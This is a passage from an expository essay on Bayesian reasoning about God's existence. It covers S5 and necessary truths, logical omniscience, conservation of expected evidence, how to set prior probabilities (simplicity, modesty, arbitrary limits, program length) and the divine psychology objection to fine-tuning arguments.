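Bass (2023), in *Evil is still evidence*, accepts S5 but denies that entailment is the only way evidence can support a necessary truth. If Superman is Clark Kent, this is necessarily true, because nothing could be distinct from itself. Someone who keeps careful watch for years and never sees the two together has observed something more probable if they are one man than if they are two. This difference in likelihood makes the observation favour the identity, even though every other fact also entails it. Reed likewise argues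 that even if any claim implies a necessary truth, the implication does not make that claim evidence for it.

Bass also objects that the argument proves too much. Astronomers learned by observation that the Evening Star and the Morning Star are both the planet Venus. Philosophers commonly take this identity to be necessary, so by Almeida's reasoning the observations could not have supported it.

Almeida has replied to both objections. He restricts the argument to things that exist in every possible world if they exist in any, such as God and numbers. Venus isn't one of these, so in some worlds the identity is not true, and it doesn't automatically get probability 1. On likelihoods, he says that if G has probability 1, supposing it true adds nothing, so P(E|G) equals P(E) for any evidence E. He says P(E|not-G) also equals P(E). But not-G then has probability 0, so the formula for P(E|not-G)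 gives 0 divided by 0.

He adds that evidence matters less and less as a prior approaches 1. If evils are half as probable if God exists as if he doesn't, they reduce a credence of 0.6 to about 0.43, but a credence of 0.9 only to about 0.82. However, the odds halve in both cases, from 1.5 to 0.75 and from 9 to 4.5. The evidence is equally strong in both, and it would have no effect only if the prior were exactly 0 or 1. The dispute therefore depends on whether a reasonable person must start with a prior of 0 or 1.

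### An unknown digit of pi

Since Almeida applies his argument to numbers, arithmetic is a fair test of it. Bass uses the trillionth digit of pi, which he does not know. Computers have calculated that digit, so a better example is digit number 10¹⁰⁰, which nobody has calculated. Its value is a necessary truth, but a person who has no reason to favour any digit should still have a credence of 0.1 that it is 3.

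Almeida's steps would not allow this. By those steps, her credence of 0.1 that the digit is 3 implies that it is possible for the digit to be 3, and in mathematics whatever is possible is necessary, so her credence must be 1. The same reasoning applies to the other nine digits, so she would have to be certain of ten claims of which only one can be true, and her credences would add up to 10. She could avoid this only by giving 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the rest, which she can't do without calculating the digit.

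She would do worse by guessing. If she gives one digit a credence of 1, her total squared error is 0 one time in ten and 2 the other nine times, so it averages 1.8. If she gives each digit 0.1, the total is always 0.81 + 9 × 0.01, or 0.90. Bass proposes a similar trial with digits that people can look up, and predicts that bets based on 0.1 will do better in the long run than bets based on 0 or 1.

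The mistake is inferring "possible" from "above 0". Her credence of 0.1 means only that the digit is 3 for all she knows, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. The S5 step needs metaphysical possibility, meaning that the digit could have been 3. For nine of the ten digits this is false, and she doesn't know which nine. Similarly, after a coin has landed, 0.5 is still the right credence in heads for anyone who hasn't looked. A person may likewise be unable to rule out a God who exists necessarily, but this doesn't show that any possible world contains one.

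The textbook rules do support Almeida, since they assign probability 1 to every logical truth. They describe a logically omniscient reasoner, one who is certain of everything that logic and mathematics settle. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, pointed out the awkward result that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

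Ian Hacking replied the same year in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", proposing that a claim is possible for a person if she does not know that it is false. She must then be certain of what she knows, but she need not know everything that follows from it. Daniel Garber made a narrower change in "Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory" (1983). His reasoner is still certain of simple logical truths but may give a credence between 0 and 1 to a claim of the form "A entails B", and Garber proved that such credences can obey the rules of probability. He wanted to explain how a theory can gain support from a fact that scientists already know. For example, astronomers had long known of a small drift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed in 1915 that his theory of gravity entailed it. Learning of this entailment could reasonably raise a person's credence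 in the theory.

A Dutch Book is a sign of irrationality only if the bettor could have used what she already knew to foresee the loss. Someone who had computed the digit could win money from a person who gave each digit 0.1, just as someone who had peeked at the coin could win money from a person who hadn't, but neither win shows that the loser was irrational.

These repairs need an account of which logical truths a reasonable person must know, and philosophers have not agreed on one. But Almeida's rule suits only a reasoner who knows every logical truth. Such a reasoner would already know whether G is true and have no use for evidence about it.

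### Whether theists need a necessary God

Not every theist thinks that God exists necessarily in the sense Almeida uses. Richard Swinburne holds that a claim has this strongest kind of necessity only if its denial entails a contradiction once we replace names such as "water" with words that give the thing's real nature, such as "H₂O". To say that there is no God is to say that nothing has a certain set of properties, and Swinburne (2012), in *What Kind of Necessary Being Could God Be?*, sees no contradiction in that. If it were contradictory, ordinary sentences such as "no one knows everything" would be impossible.

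Swinburne (2015), in *Could God be a necessary being?*, traces the stronger view to Leibniz and argues that it is implausible. In some earlier writings he held that God is necessary only in the sense that nothing causes him to exist. By 2015 he favoured an account between the two, which he found in Aquinas. Denying God's existence would not be a contradiction on either of Swinburne's accounts, so Almeida's argument does not apply to his God. The philosopher J. N. Findlay thought that such a God would not be worthy of worship, because the non-existence of a being worthy of worship must be unthinkable. He concluded that there can be no God of the usual kind.

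Rasmussen, in *Does Atheism Entail a Contradiction?*, offers a counterexample to Swinburne's general rule that denying that something exists never entails a contradiction. If there are no truths, then it is true that there are no truths, so there is at least one truth. Swinburne granted the point and narrowed his rule to things with causal powers. Rasmussen doubts the narrower rule too, because failing to see a contradiction doesn't show that there is none. So it remains open whether God's existence would be necessary, and a person may divide her credence in God between a necessary God and one who could have failed to exist. Omni-theism by itself doesn't settle the question, because it is a claim about what God is like and what he did, not about whether he had to exist.

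Evidence can also bear on what is possible. It once looked contradictory to say that light consists of both particles and waves, since a particle is in one place and a wave is spread out. But Swinburne notes that this hypothesis explains interference, the photoelectric effect and other phenomena that neither the particle theory nor the wave theory can explain alone. The experiments make it probable that the hypothesis is true, and therefore that it is possible. Someone who doubts that a mind without a body is possible shouldn't give theism a credence of 0 for that reason, because the doubt could be mistaken.

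### Ultimates that predict nothing

Some believers claim that something exists but say that nobody can describe it. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, denied that we can justifiably say anything positive about God's nature. The writer Karen Armstrong, whom Law discusses, calls "God" a symbol of "indescribable transcendence" and thinks that the problem of evil rests on a misunderstanding of the word. Such a claim may be true, and a person may have a credence in it, but, as with Hick's Real, it does not imply a likelihood for any evidence.

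As with the catch-all, an unknown likelihood leaves a wide range of possible new credences. To keep her credence unchanged, a believer would have to say that the fact is exactly as probable on the ultimate as on its rivals taken together, and she has no more basis for that probability than for any other.

Beauty and answered prayer can't support an ultimate that predicts nothing, and suffering can't count against it. Armstrong also says that "God" points to absolute goodness and justice. That gives some basis for a likelihood, but it also makes suffering relevant again. Law suspects a "merry-go-round of evasion", in which believers drop the belief when an atheist attacks it and take it up again when the threat has passed. A believer can avoid this by saying which traits she affirms and accepting what follows from them. If she affirms none, her ultimate belongs with the catch-all, and she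 can still compare theism with naturalism by their ratio.

People can reject a claim without understanding it. In another of Law's examples, Fred, who often invents creatures and gives them odd names, announces that the Quarmsquoggle exists. Anyone who knows Fred can reasonably give this claim a very low credence because of his record, even though they don't know what a Quarmsquoggle is and so couldn't look for one.

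In *Skeptheism*, Mizrahi argues that even if we can describe God, no observed effect can give us good reason to believe that God caused it. Researchers could infer that a virus causes AIDS because they could compare people with and without the virus, and people with and without the symptoms. But we have only one universe and cannot compare it with others that God did or did not make.

Likelihoods don't have to come from controlled comparison. Cosmologists could choose between the big bang and steady-state theories without a second universe because the theories predicted different observations. Mizrahi is right that nobody can learn how a God behaves by counting cases. The theist must instead work out what a being with God's power, knowledge and goodness would have reason to do, and skeptical theists doubt that we can judge this.

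### What the opposite result must do

If a piece of evidence would raise a credence, its absence must lower it. H is true either with E or without it, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E).

The present credence is therefore an average of the two credences the person might end up with, weighted by how probable each outcome is. This rule is known as conservation of expected evidence. Suppose that Ruth has a credence of 0.40 in God and is about to learn whether a particular prayer was answered. She thinks there is a 0.25 chance that it was, and that an answer would raise her credence to 0.50. These figures are illustrations, but once she has chosen them she cannot also choose what an unanswered prayer would do:

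0.40 = 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × P(H|not E), so P(H|not E) = 0.275/0.75, or about 0.37.

The fall is smaller than the rise because Ruth expected no answer. The two balance on average, since a rise of 0.10 one time in four offsets a fall of 0.033 three times in four.

Ruth might also count an unanswered prayer as a good sign, because God tests the faithful, and raise her credence to 0.45. Her average credence after the news would then be 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.46. If she believes that both results favour God, she should already be at 0.46, and the news should move her up to 0.50 or down to 0.45. An atheist can make the same mistake. If he starts at 0.40, and would drop to 0.37 after silence but stay at 0.40 after an answer because he would call it coincidence, his average is about 0.38. He should either be at 0.38 already or let an answer count in God's favour.

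The rule doesn't require the two effects to be equal in size. If an event has only a 0.001 chance of happening and would raise Ruth's credence from 0.40 to 0.90, her credence falls only to about 0.3995 if it doesn't happen. She can therefore reasonably treat a spectacular miracle as strong evidence and an ordinary day without one as almost none. The simplest safeguard is to write down, before looking, what her credence would be after each result, and to check that the average of these, weighted by the probability of each result, equals her current credence.

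## Setting the starting credences

Each rival hypothesis needs a starting credence before any evidence is counted, and the rules of probability require only that these credences add up to 1. On ordinary questions, background knowledge supplies the values. A doctor, for example, knows how common a disease is before seeing the patient. But the more a theory covers, the less evidence remains outside it, and Swinburne (2005), in *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning*, infers that a theory of everything has no background evidence. Its starting credence has to come from its intrinsic probability, which depends only on its content.

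Philosophers disagree about how to derive a starting credence from a hypothesis's content. Huemer (2025), in *The Probability of God*, thinks nobody has a good general account of how to do this. Existing methods give theism a starting credence anywhere from about a third to almost zero.

### Simplicity

Swinburne judges a hypothesis's intrinsic probability by its scope and simplicity. A hypothesis has wide scope if it makes many detailed claims, and the more it claims, the more chances it has to be wrong. It is simple if it posits few things, few kinds of thing and few properties, if we can readily observe or experience those properties, and if the mathematical relations between them are simple. Swinburne (2010) argues in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* that simplicity counts for more than scope. He takes theism and naturalism to have equal scope, since both are theories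 of everything, so only simplicity can make one intrinsically more probable than the other.

Swinburne's reason for treating simplicity as a sign of truth comes from science. Newton's law makes gravity weaken with the square of distance. Countless other laws fit every measurement so far equally well, including one with an extra term that stays at zero until the galaxies are as far apart on average as they will be tomorrow. Yet nobody gives all these laws equal credence. Without some standard independent of the data, any prediction about tomorrow would be as good as any other. This shows that we need such a standard, but not that Swinburne's list is the right one, and he allows that his account may need correcting.

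Swinburne then argues that God is the simplest kind of person there could be. A person must have some power, some beliefs and some choice. Zero and infinity are simpler than any particular large number, so unlimited power is simpler than a great deal of power. Swinburne notes that physicists preferred to think light had infinite speed until they had data against it. A being who can do anything at will must know what the options are, which requires knowing the whole past and every necessary truth, including truths about what is good. Swinburne adds that God is perfectly free, meaning that no irrational desires influence him. Because this is the absence of something, it doesn't make God less simple. A being who knows what is good and has no contrary desires will do it. Swinburne thus reduces God to one essential property, everlasting omnipotence, and the absence of irrational influences. The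 drawback is that this God lives in time and doesn't know in advance what he will freely choose.

On his account, naturalism starts with either a vast number of particles that all happen to behave alike or one first object whose properties are exactly right for producing them. He considers the simplest object he can think of, a single particle without size that has the power to make a good universe. Unlike God, this particle would also need a location, a fixed tendency to use its power, since it cannot choose, and a second power to stop other things from producing bad results.

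Even so, Swinburne thinks that theism has a low intrinsic probability because, before any evidence, the most likely possibility is that nothing exists. Jeremy Gwiazda challenged him to give figures that obey the rules of probability and still favour God. In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, Swinburne (2011) offered some sample values. He gives God's existence an intrinsic probability of 0.01, and three rival explanations of a world like ours 0.0005, 0.00001 and a still smaller number. A different sort of world without God gets 0.005, which leaves about 0.98 for there being nothing. He puts the probability of a world like ours at roughly a half if God exists, and at 1 on each rival explanation. Multiplying the two probabilities for each explanation gives 0.005 for God and about 0.0005 for the rivals together, so the credence in God after the evidence is about 0.91.

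Gwiazda first objected that if God would make a world like ours with probability one half, God can be at most twice as intrinsically probable as such a world, or the posterior would exceed 1. But if simplicity determines intrinsic probability and God is far simpler than the world, God should be many times more probable than the world. Swinburne replied that simplicity directly determines only the probability of explanations. A world gets its probability from the explanations that would produce it, so a God who would make our sort of world half the time gives it at least half his own probability. Gwiazda also argued that if God and three rivals are the only possible explanations of the world, their priors must add up to 1 and so cannot all be small. Swinburne answered that their probabilities must add up to 1 only once we know that the world exists. Both replies are sound, but they show only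 that Swinburne's numbers are consistent and give no reason to accept them.

The same figures show how much a prior depends on what a person already takes as known. Poston's background information includes the fact that something exists. If we include it with Swinburne's sample values, we drop the 0.98 assigned to there being nothing and scale up the rest to sum to 1, and God's prior rises from 0.01 to about 0.64. The posterior is still 0.91. Comparing Swinburne's 0.01 with Poston's one third therefore doesn't show that Swinburne is more sceptical.

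### Objections to a simple God

Poston, who is sympathetic to Swinburne's project, finds a tension in it. One of Swinburne's criteria for simplicity is that we can readily observe the properties a theory posits. Nobody can observe a being of pure intentional power as they observe a rock, so theism does worse on this criterion than any physical rival. Swinburne can reply that we know power, belief and choice from our own actions. However, we know them only in limited, embodied creatures. Poston also asks why ease of observation should make a theory more likely to be true, when it seems only to make the theory easier to check.

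Swinburne's derivation of God's goodness works only if believing that an act is good is enough to make one want to do it. Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that most theories of motivation leave a gap between the two, so a being could know everything about goodness and care more about something else. Poston replies that Swinburne's view of motivation is a necessary truth if it is true at all, so theists add nothing to their hypothesis by relying on it. But a person can be unsure of a necessary truth, as with the unknown digit of pi, and her uncertainty carries over to whether a limitless mind would be good. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in Swinburne's view of motivation, and thinks that if it is false, a limitless mind has a 0.1 probability of being morally perfect. Her probability that such a mind is morally perfect should then be (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.1), or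 0.55, where Swinburne would use 1.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* (August 2026) disputes the claim that a limitless mind is simple. It responds to Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who defends theism and describes God as a mind without limit. Alexander objects that removing a limit means adding an ability. By the same reasoning, a starship would be simpler than a biplane, because we could describe it as an aircraft without limits.

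A reader pointed out that a thing can be hard to build but easy to describe. Alexander agreed that he had put the point badly, and in his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten he turned to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes or simulates a thing. By his figures, a program for a nematode worm's mind takes a few hundred kilobytes, and GPT-5, a large AI model, takes about ten terabytes. The phrase "mind without limits" takes 19 bytes, but it is not a program that anyone could run to get God's answers. People who turn program length into priors usually halve the prior for each extra bit. By that rule, if the program for theism were 20 bits longer than the one for naturalism, the starting odds would be about a million to one against theism.

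Adelstein answers that a limit makes a theory worse when the shortest description starts with the unlimited version and subtracts from it, or when the limit is arbitrary. An infinite universe is a better hypothesis than one exactly ten quintillion metres across, although it contains more. Alexander accepts a similar example about possible worlds, but he denies that a mind is a basic item like space. Theists can respond that program length depends on the programming language, and that if minds are fundamental, the right language has a one-word command for them. Alexander replies that brains build up thought neuron by neuron instead of using such a shortcut, and that injuries, drugs and genes alter thought.

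Program length may also be the wrong measure for God. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program, however long, can settle every mathematical question. An omniscient mind therefore has no program, and its prior on this measure would be zero. A theist can fairly object that the measure assumes a computer could simulate whatever exists, which is part of what she denies. Alexander's argument therefore supports a very low prior for someone who is sure of that assumption, and a higher one for someone who is not.

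### Modesty and coherence

Draper does without simplicity. As Wilson (2018), in *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism*, reports, he judges intrinsic probability by modesty and coherence. A modest hypothesis adds little that could turn out false, and a coherent one has parts that fit together. Draper uses these standards in his low priors argument, which has two premises:

1. Taken as a whole, the evidence gives omni-theism no advantage over source physicalism.
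2. Source physicalism starts out far ahead of omni-theism, before we count any evidence.

If both are true, source physicalism is many times more probable than omni-theism all things considered, and omni-theism is very probably false. If Draper is right, unclear evidence leaves theism at its very low starting probability, so the reasonable response is disbelief, not the agnosticism that many people think is appropriate.

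Draper's defence of premise 2 begins with source physicalism, the view that the physical world produced the mental one, and source idealism, the view that the mental world produced the physical one. The two views are equally specific, posit the same things and seem equally coherent, differing only over which world caused the other. Draper follows Hume in holding that we learn about causes by observation, so we cannot know beforehand which direction is more likely. He concludes that the two views start out equally probable. But omni-theism is only one very specific version of source idealism. In the earlier illustration, each "source" view had a prior of 0.4 and omni-theism had 0.036. That makes source physicalism about eleven times as probable as omni-theism, so if the evidence is neutral, the credence in omni-theism can be at most 1/12, or about 0.08.

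In the same example, if Swinburne is right that unlimited power brings knowledge and goodness with it, omni-theism's prior is 0.1, source physicalism is only four times as probable, and the upper limit on omni-theism's probability rises to 0.2. So whether Draper can conclude that omni-theism is "very probably false" depends largely on whether God's perfections do follow from unlimited power.

Wilson argues that considerations of fundamentality show Draper must do more to justify giving the two views equal starting credences. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, whose work Wilson cites, holds that the things a theory treats as fundamental count against it, but the things that derive from them don't. If we adopt this principle, it isn't enough that both views posit minds and bodies. We must compare how much a fundamental physical world counts against one view with how much a fundamental mental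 world counts against the other, and the symmetry between the views' names doesn't guarantee that these are equal. The principle alone doesn't favour the mental side, since a physical world with a few kinds of particle might count less against a theory than a mental one would.

The starting credence in source idealism would have to be much higher than that in source physicalism to make theism competitive without any other change. Suppose source idealism had a credence of 0.6 and source physicalism 0.2. With the other figures unchanged, omni-theism would have 0.054, and source physicalism would still be almost four times as probable. If God's perfections also come as a package, omni-theism would have 0.15, close to source physicalism's 0.2.

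Draper defends premise 1 by accusing theists of understating the evidence, because they cite a general fact that favours theism and ignore a more specific fact about the same subject that favours source physicalism. For example, perhaps the complexity of the universe is more probable if God exists. But scientists have also found that this complexity grew out of a much simpler early universe and rests on a few kinds of particle. We should expect such a simple physical source if there is no God, whereas if God exists, he is already the simple source and a physical one isn't needed. Draper thinks that similar pairs of facts cancel much of the usual case for theism.

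Theists could answer that source physicalism's modesty counts against it once the evidence is considered. It covers every way in which a physical world might have come first, and its likelihood is an average over all of them. If conscious life appears in very few of those worlds, the average is low. Draper needs a rival with little enough content to start with a much higher credence than theism, but enough to predict the evidence about as well. Premise 1 therefore depends on weighing suffering, consciousness and the other evidence in detail.

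### Ruling out arbitrary limits

Poston sets priors partly by checking whether a hypothesis leaves a finite limit unexplained. A creator with a particular large amount of power, for example, leaves us wondering why it has that amount. Poston thinks a good ultimate theory has no such unexplained limits, and that its basic quantities are either zero or unlimited. He supports this with an argument from the philosopher Calum Miller, which compares the law "all As are Bs" with "all As are Bs except one", "except two" and so on without end. Evidence can make the exceptionless law probable, so that law must start with more probability than all the versions with exceptions combined.

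Only theism, naturalism and impersonal axiarchism pass this test, so he gives each a credence of one third. He thinks the exact number of hypotheses matters little. If ten passed, theism would start at 1/10, and evidence could still raise even a prior of 1/100. His approach would fail only if the list were endless. Against Draper, he argues that most versions of source idealism, such as two finite minds working together, involve arbitrary limits and so deserve almost no credence. Theism therefore gets most of source idealism's share.

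Poston applies the same test to naturalism and rejects the version on which there is only one universe. The strength of the strong nuclear force, which binds the nuclei of atoms, falls within the extremely narrow range that lets stars make carbon and oxygen, and he finds it implausible that such a value should have no explanation. The only naturalism he thinks plausible holds that every possible universe exists. Richard Carrier, a historian and atheist writer, complains that Poston never correctly describes any relevant form of naturalism. Many naturalists do believe in a single universe, and many who accept others don't think that every possible one exists.

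Intrinsic probability is supposed to come before empirical evidence, but physicists learned the strength of the strong force by measurement. Someone who lowers her prior in single-universe naturalism because of that value, and later counts the fine-tuning of the constants against it, has used the same fact twice. She can avoid this by objecting only that such a universe must have some unexplained numbers, whatever they are. That objection is weaker, because physicists already accept many constants they can measure but not explain.

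Swinburne also objects to axiarchism because we know of many things that people or natural causes have produced, but of nothing that exists simply because it is good that it should. Poston replies that fit with everyday experience hardly matters for a theory of everything. That reply also protects theism from the objection that we have no everyday experience of minds without bodies. A theist who uses Swinburne's objection against axiarchism should expect a naturalist to use it against theism.

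### Whether God is possible

Huemer raises the possibility that God's prior is zero because an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator is impossible, and he lists several arguments for this. An all-powerful being could apparently make a stone too heavy for itself to lift. A being who knows all its future acts seems unable to do otherwise. A morally perfect being must do the best thing it can, but perhaps for every possible world there is a better one. Huemer also suspects that unlimited power and knowledge are impossible in the same way as infinite speed, which is impossible because an object that moved infinitely fast for one second would not end up anywhere.

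The last argument challenges Swinburne, who treats infinite speed as the model of a simple hypothesis. If Huemer is right, a hypothesis can be very simple and still be impossible. Swinburne has answers to several of the other arguments. His God can do only what is logically possible, does not know his own future free choices, and does a good act when there is no best one. But believers who want the traditional God cannot use Swinburne's definition to avoid the foreknowledge problem and then return to their own.

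Huemer calls these arguments controversial. Someone who is unsure about them should discount her prior for omni-theism rather than set it at zero. If she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that at least one of them succeeds, and would otherwise give omni-theism 0.10, her prior is 0.7 × 0.10, or 0.07. Huemer gives no figure for his own prior but says it is lower than Adelstein's. He considers fine-tuning a reasonable argument for a designer but doubts that any designer is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, so he evidently thinks these extra perfections make the hypothesis much less probable.

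### A penalty for hidden agents

Alexander's main argument would apply even if God were simple. He imagines a society that seriously debates whether aliens helped Napoleon. The aliens would explain how a nobody from Corsica became an emperor, how he won while outnumbered and why nobody saw them, since advanced aliens can hide. Alexander objects that "a powerful hidden entity wanted exactly this" can explain anything, and better than any ordinary explanation. He says such explanations will always win unless we penalise them in advance.

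The penalty on a hypothesis about hidden agents comes from its added content, which lowers its prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden aliens have a prior of 0.01, and that there are a million outcomes in European history they might equally well have wanted. "Aliens wanted Napoleon to rise" then has a prior of one in a hundred million. It makes his rise certain, but its prior is a million times lower than the prior for hidden aliens in general. Someone who infers the aliens' wishes from the result but keeps the prior of 0.01 has left out that reduction. If she includes it, she needs no special rule against hidden agents.

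The penalty should therefore depend on how much we can say about the agent's aims before we look at what happened. Adelstein points out that we blame a burglar we never saw for missing valuables. Alexander replies that we know burglars exist. We also know what they want. Adelstein argues that theists don't invent odd motives for God either, since they suppose only that a perfect being would prefer life to drifting clouds of hydrogen. Alexander doubts this, because a perfect being might create nothing, to avoid causing suffering, or might create only bliss. Omni-theism should get a much smaller penalty than the alien theory if Adelstein is right about what perfect goodness implies. If Alexander is right, theists have been inferring what God wants from what the world is like.

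Adelstein also says that God explains about thirty features of the world, while a conspiracy theory explains one or two. Alexander answers that the aliens explain thirty features of Napoleon's career, such as his victories at Austerlitz and Jena and his escape from Elba. The number of features matters less than how surprising each is once we know the others. After Austerlitz, anyone who thinks Napoleon was simply a brilliant general will find Jena much less surprising, so Jena adds little to the case for aliens.

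### The record of natural explanations

People once explained thunder by a storm god and sunshine by a sun god. Alexander argues that they gave up such explanations one after another as they learned more laws of nature, and that we should expect the same for the remaining puzzles. One could try to put a number on this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n successes and no failures, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If 98 mysteries had all turned out to have natural explanations, the probability that the next one has a natural explanation would be 0.99.

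But the remaining puzzles may differ in kind from those already solved. Physicists used laws to explain lightning, which is an event within nature. Why there is a universe with laws at all is a different sort of question, and earlier successes did not answer it. The count of solved puzzles is also biased, because scientists rarely record a puzzle as solved until they have a natural solution. A reader of Alexander's blog objected, citing the physicist Stephen Barr's view that people did not originally posit gods to fill gaps in their understanding. Alexander responded with myths that look very much like explanations, such as the stories of why snakes have no legs.

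The record counts against some gods far more than others. Suppose its probability is 1 on naturalism and 0.01 on the hypothesis of a storm god who throws the lightning himself. The Bayes factor against the storm god is then 100. Omni-theists usually believe that God works through the laws he sustains, and Swinburne thinks God has a reason to keep nature regular, because people can make responsible choices only if they can predict the results. If the record's probability on omni-theism is 0.5, the factor against it is only 2. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between the two factors is realistic. Because we know the record from experience, it is evidence and does not belong in an intrinsic probability. A person may still include it in her prior, as long as she does not count it again later.

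### What each prior demands of the evidence

A prior matters in practice because it determines how strong the evidence must be. A credence of 0.5 means posterior odds of 1 to 1, so reaching it requires a Bayes factor equal to the prior odds against the hypothesis.

| Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 0.5 | Facts with a factor of 10 that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
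| 0.01 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 6 |

These factors compare a hypothesis with its denial, which for theism means every rival, including the catch-all. The last column assumes that each fact still has a factor of 10 after the person has counted the others. The table also shows that evidence can overcome a low prior, since six such facts would bring a one-in-a-million hypothesis to even odds. Priors of 0.1 and 0.001 differ by a factor of about 100, so two people who hold them will need very strong evidence to agree.

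One way to handle disagreement between methods is to average the credences they give. Suppose a person is equally confident in a method that gives theism 0.1 and one that gives it one in a million. Her average is about 0.05, so she needs a Bayes factor of about 19 to reach even odds. Almost all of that average comes from the more generous method. Adelstein relies on this effect when he argues that if there is even a 1% chance that some account of God's simplicity succeeds, and that account gives God a prior of at least 1%, then God's prior is at least 1 in 10,000.

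Alexander compares this to Pascal's wager and says that the same reasoning would have us take seriously the idea that perfectly simple gremlins reconcile quantum mechanics with relativity. He admits that he has no good solution. A partial answer is that mutually exclusive hypotheses must share a total credence of 1, so no more than ten thousand of them can have 1 in 10,000 each, and one could invent endless alternatives to the gremlins. Adelstein's minimum therefore depends on having good reasons to think that God belongs on a short list of hypotheses. Poston's ban on arbitrary limits is meant to supply those reasons, and the dispute over whether a limitless mind is simple is about whether it does.

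Averaging gives a single number but hides where it came from, so it is better to keep a range of priors. Someone who takes all these arguments seriously, and counts the existence of something as background, might let her prior in omni-theism range from 0.001 to one third. If the evidence then favoured omni-theism over its denial by a factor of 50, her credence would be between about 0.05 and 0.96. Her conclusion would then depend on her prior, and she should go back to the arguments about simplicity and arbitrary limits. If the evidence favoured the denial by a factor of 50, her credence would be between about 0.00002 and 0.01, and the choice of prior would hardly affect whether she should believe in omni-theism.

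Each end of the range also needs a full set of credences. If omni-theism has 0.001, then naturalism, lesser creators, axiarchism, other impersonal ultimates and the catch-all must share the other 0.999, and how they share it will affect how the evidence changes her credences. She should write down both sets, with the argument for each, before she weighs the evidence, so that she does not adjust them later to get the answer she wants.

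## Deciding what a personal God would be expected to do

After setting her starting credences, a person needs likelihoods. Physicists can often calculate theirs from equations, but nobody can do that for a personal God, because what he produces depends on what he wants. Anna knew her son's habits, so she could say how probable a lit kitchen was if he had come. If she had known only that her visitor could do anything, she would have had no idea whether to expect a light.

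Every likelihood on theism depends on an assumption about God's aims, which theists infer from his goodness. If it would be good for there to be creatures who love one another, a morally perfect being has a reason to make some, and if it is bad for a child to suffer, he has a reason to prevent it. Power alone implies no aims, since an all-powerful being could make any possible world, or none. Power and knowledge matter because they enable God to achieve his aims. A good doctor may lose a patient because she has no drug that works or because she misreads a scan, but an all-powerful and all-knowing doctor would not fail for either reason.

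Knowing that God has a reason to do something doesn't tell us how probable it is that he would do it, because reasons can conflict and several courses of action may be good. The likelihood is therefore an average over the aims God might have, weighted by their probabilities, as the likelihood on "not theism" was an average over its versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perfectly good God has a 0.5 probability of wanting creatures who can think and love, a 0.2 probability of wanting a beautiful world with nobody in it, and a 0.3 probability of creating nothing. Suppose also that a universe fit for bodily life has a probability of 0.6 if he wants thinking creatures (he might make pure spirits instead), 0.1 if he wants a beautiful, empty world, and 0 if he creates nothing. The probability of such a universe given God is then (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.32. Almost all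 of that depends on the 0.5, so a critic will ask how that number was chosen.

### The divine psychology objection

Critics object that we have no basis for such numbers. Donahue calls this the divine psychology objection. One version concerns God's preferences. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues that the less a supposed designer resembles a human, the less we know about how to infer design. An archaeologist recognises a chipped flint as a tool because she knows what people want tools for. Graham Oppy, an atheist philosopher, doubts that we can conclude much about a universe from only the hypothesis that an intelligent being designed it. For all we know, such a being would like a universe with one iron atom, or fourteen argon atoms scattered across billions of light years.

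Another version, from the philosopher Neil Manson, concerns God's options. If we know of no preference on God's part, the probability that he would make a life-permitting universe is the number of ways he could make one divided by the number of ways he could make any universe. But he could also create minds without bodies, or keep creatures alive by miracle in a universe whose laws would otherwise kill them. We don't know how many options he has in total, so we can't calculate the probability.

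Even if a life-permitting universe is very improbable without God, we still need to judge what God would be expected to do. The philosopher Michael Rota illustrates this with a poker dealer who deals himself three royal flushes in a row. Any other particular series of three hands is just as improbable by chance, yet only the royal flushes make you conclude that he is cheating, because you know what a cheat would want. Similarly, Donahue notes that a given person's winning the lottery is very improbable by chance, but it is no more probable if God exists, unless God takes a special interest in that person's winning.

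Some defenders of design put the probability that God would make a life-permitting universe at only one in a billion. This looks like a concession, but it is still far higher than the probability they assign to such a universe under naturalism. Manson (2018), in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics*, denies that it is generous. He objects that nobody has shown the probability given God to be larger than the tiny one under naturalism, and choosing a small number doesn't answer this objection if the true value might be far smaller.

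### Evidence that would convince almost anyone

John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs reply by imagining overwhelming evidence for God, such as every sick person recovering whenever they prayed, or the stars moving to spell out the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of Christian belief. This would make almost anyone more confident that God exists. But someone who thinks God's mind is too strange for us to guess what he would do must also say that we can't guess whether he would write in the stars. Manson's fraction has the same problem, since nobody knows how many ways God could reveal himself. Barnes uses these cases as a test in *A Reasonable Little Question*, arguing that we should reject any objection to the fine-tuning argument that would also defeat an argument from evidence this strong.

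Manson answers that a person can doubt one claim about God's mind without doubting them all. Donahue agrees, but says this depends on the reason for the doubt. If the reason is that God's mind is too different from ours, it applies to writing a creed in the stars as much as to making a universe. A sceptic who would accept such a creed as evidence for God therefore needs a reason for doubt that applies only to making universes.

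Donahue concludes that the test defeats the sceptics' arguments that we cannot know how probable it is that God would make a universe like this, but that the probability might still be extremely small. A sceptic can also fall back on the weaker complaint that nobody has yet given a reason to think it is not small, and the star example does not answer that. Barnes holds that the naturalist must argue that the probability is tiny or unknowable. Donahue disagrees, because anyone who offers an argument has to support its premises, and one premise here is that the probability is not extremely small.

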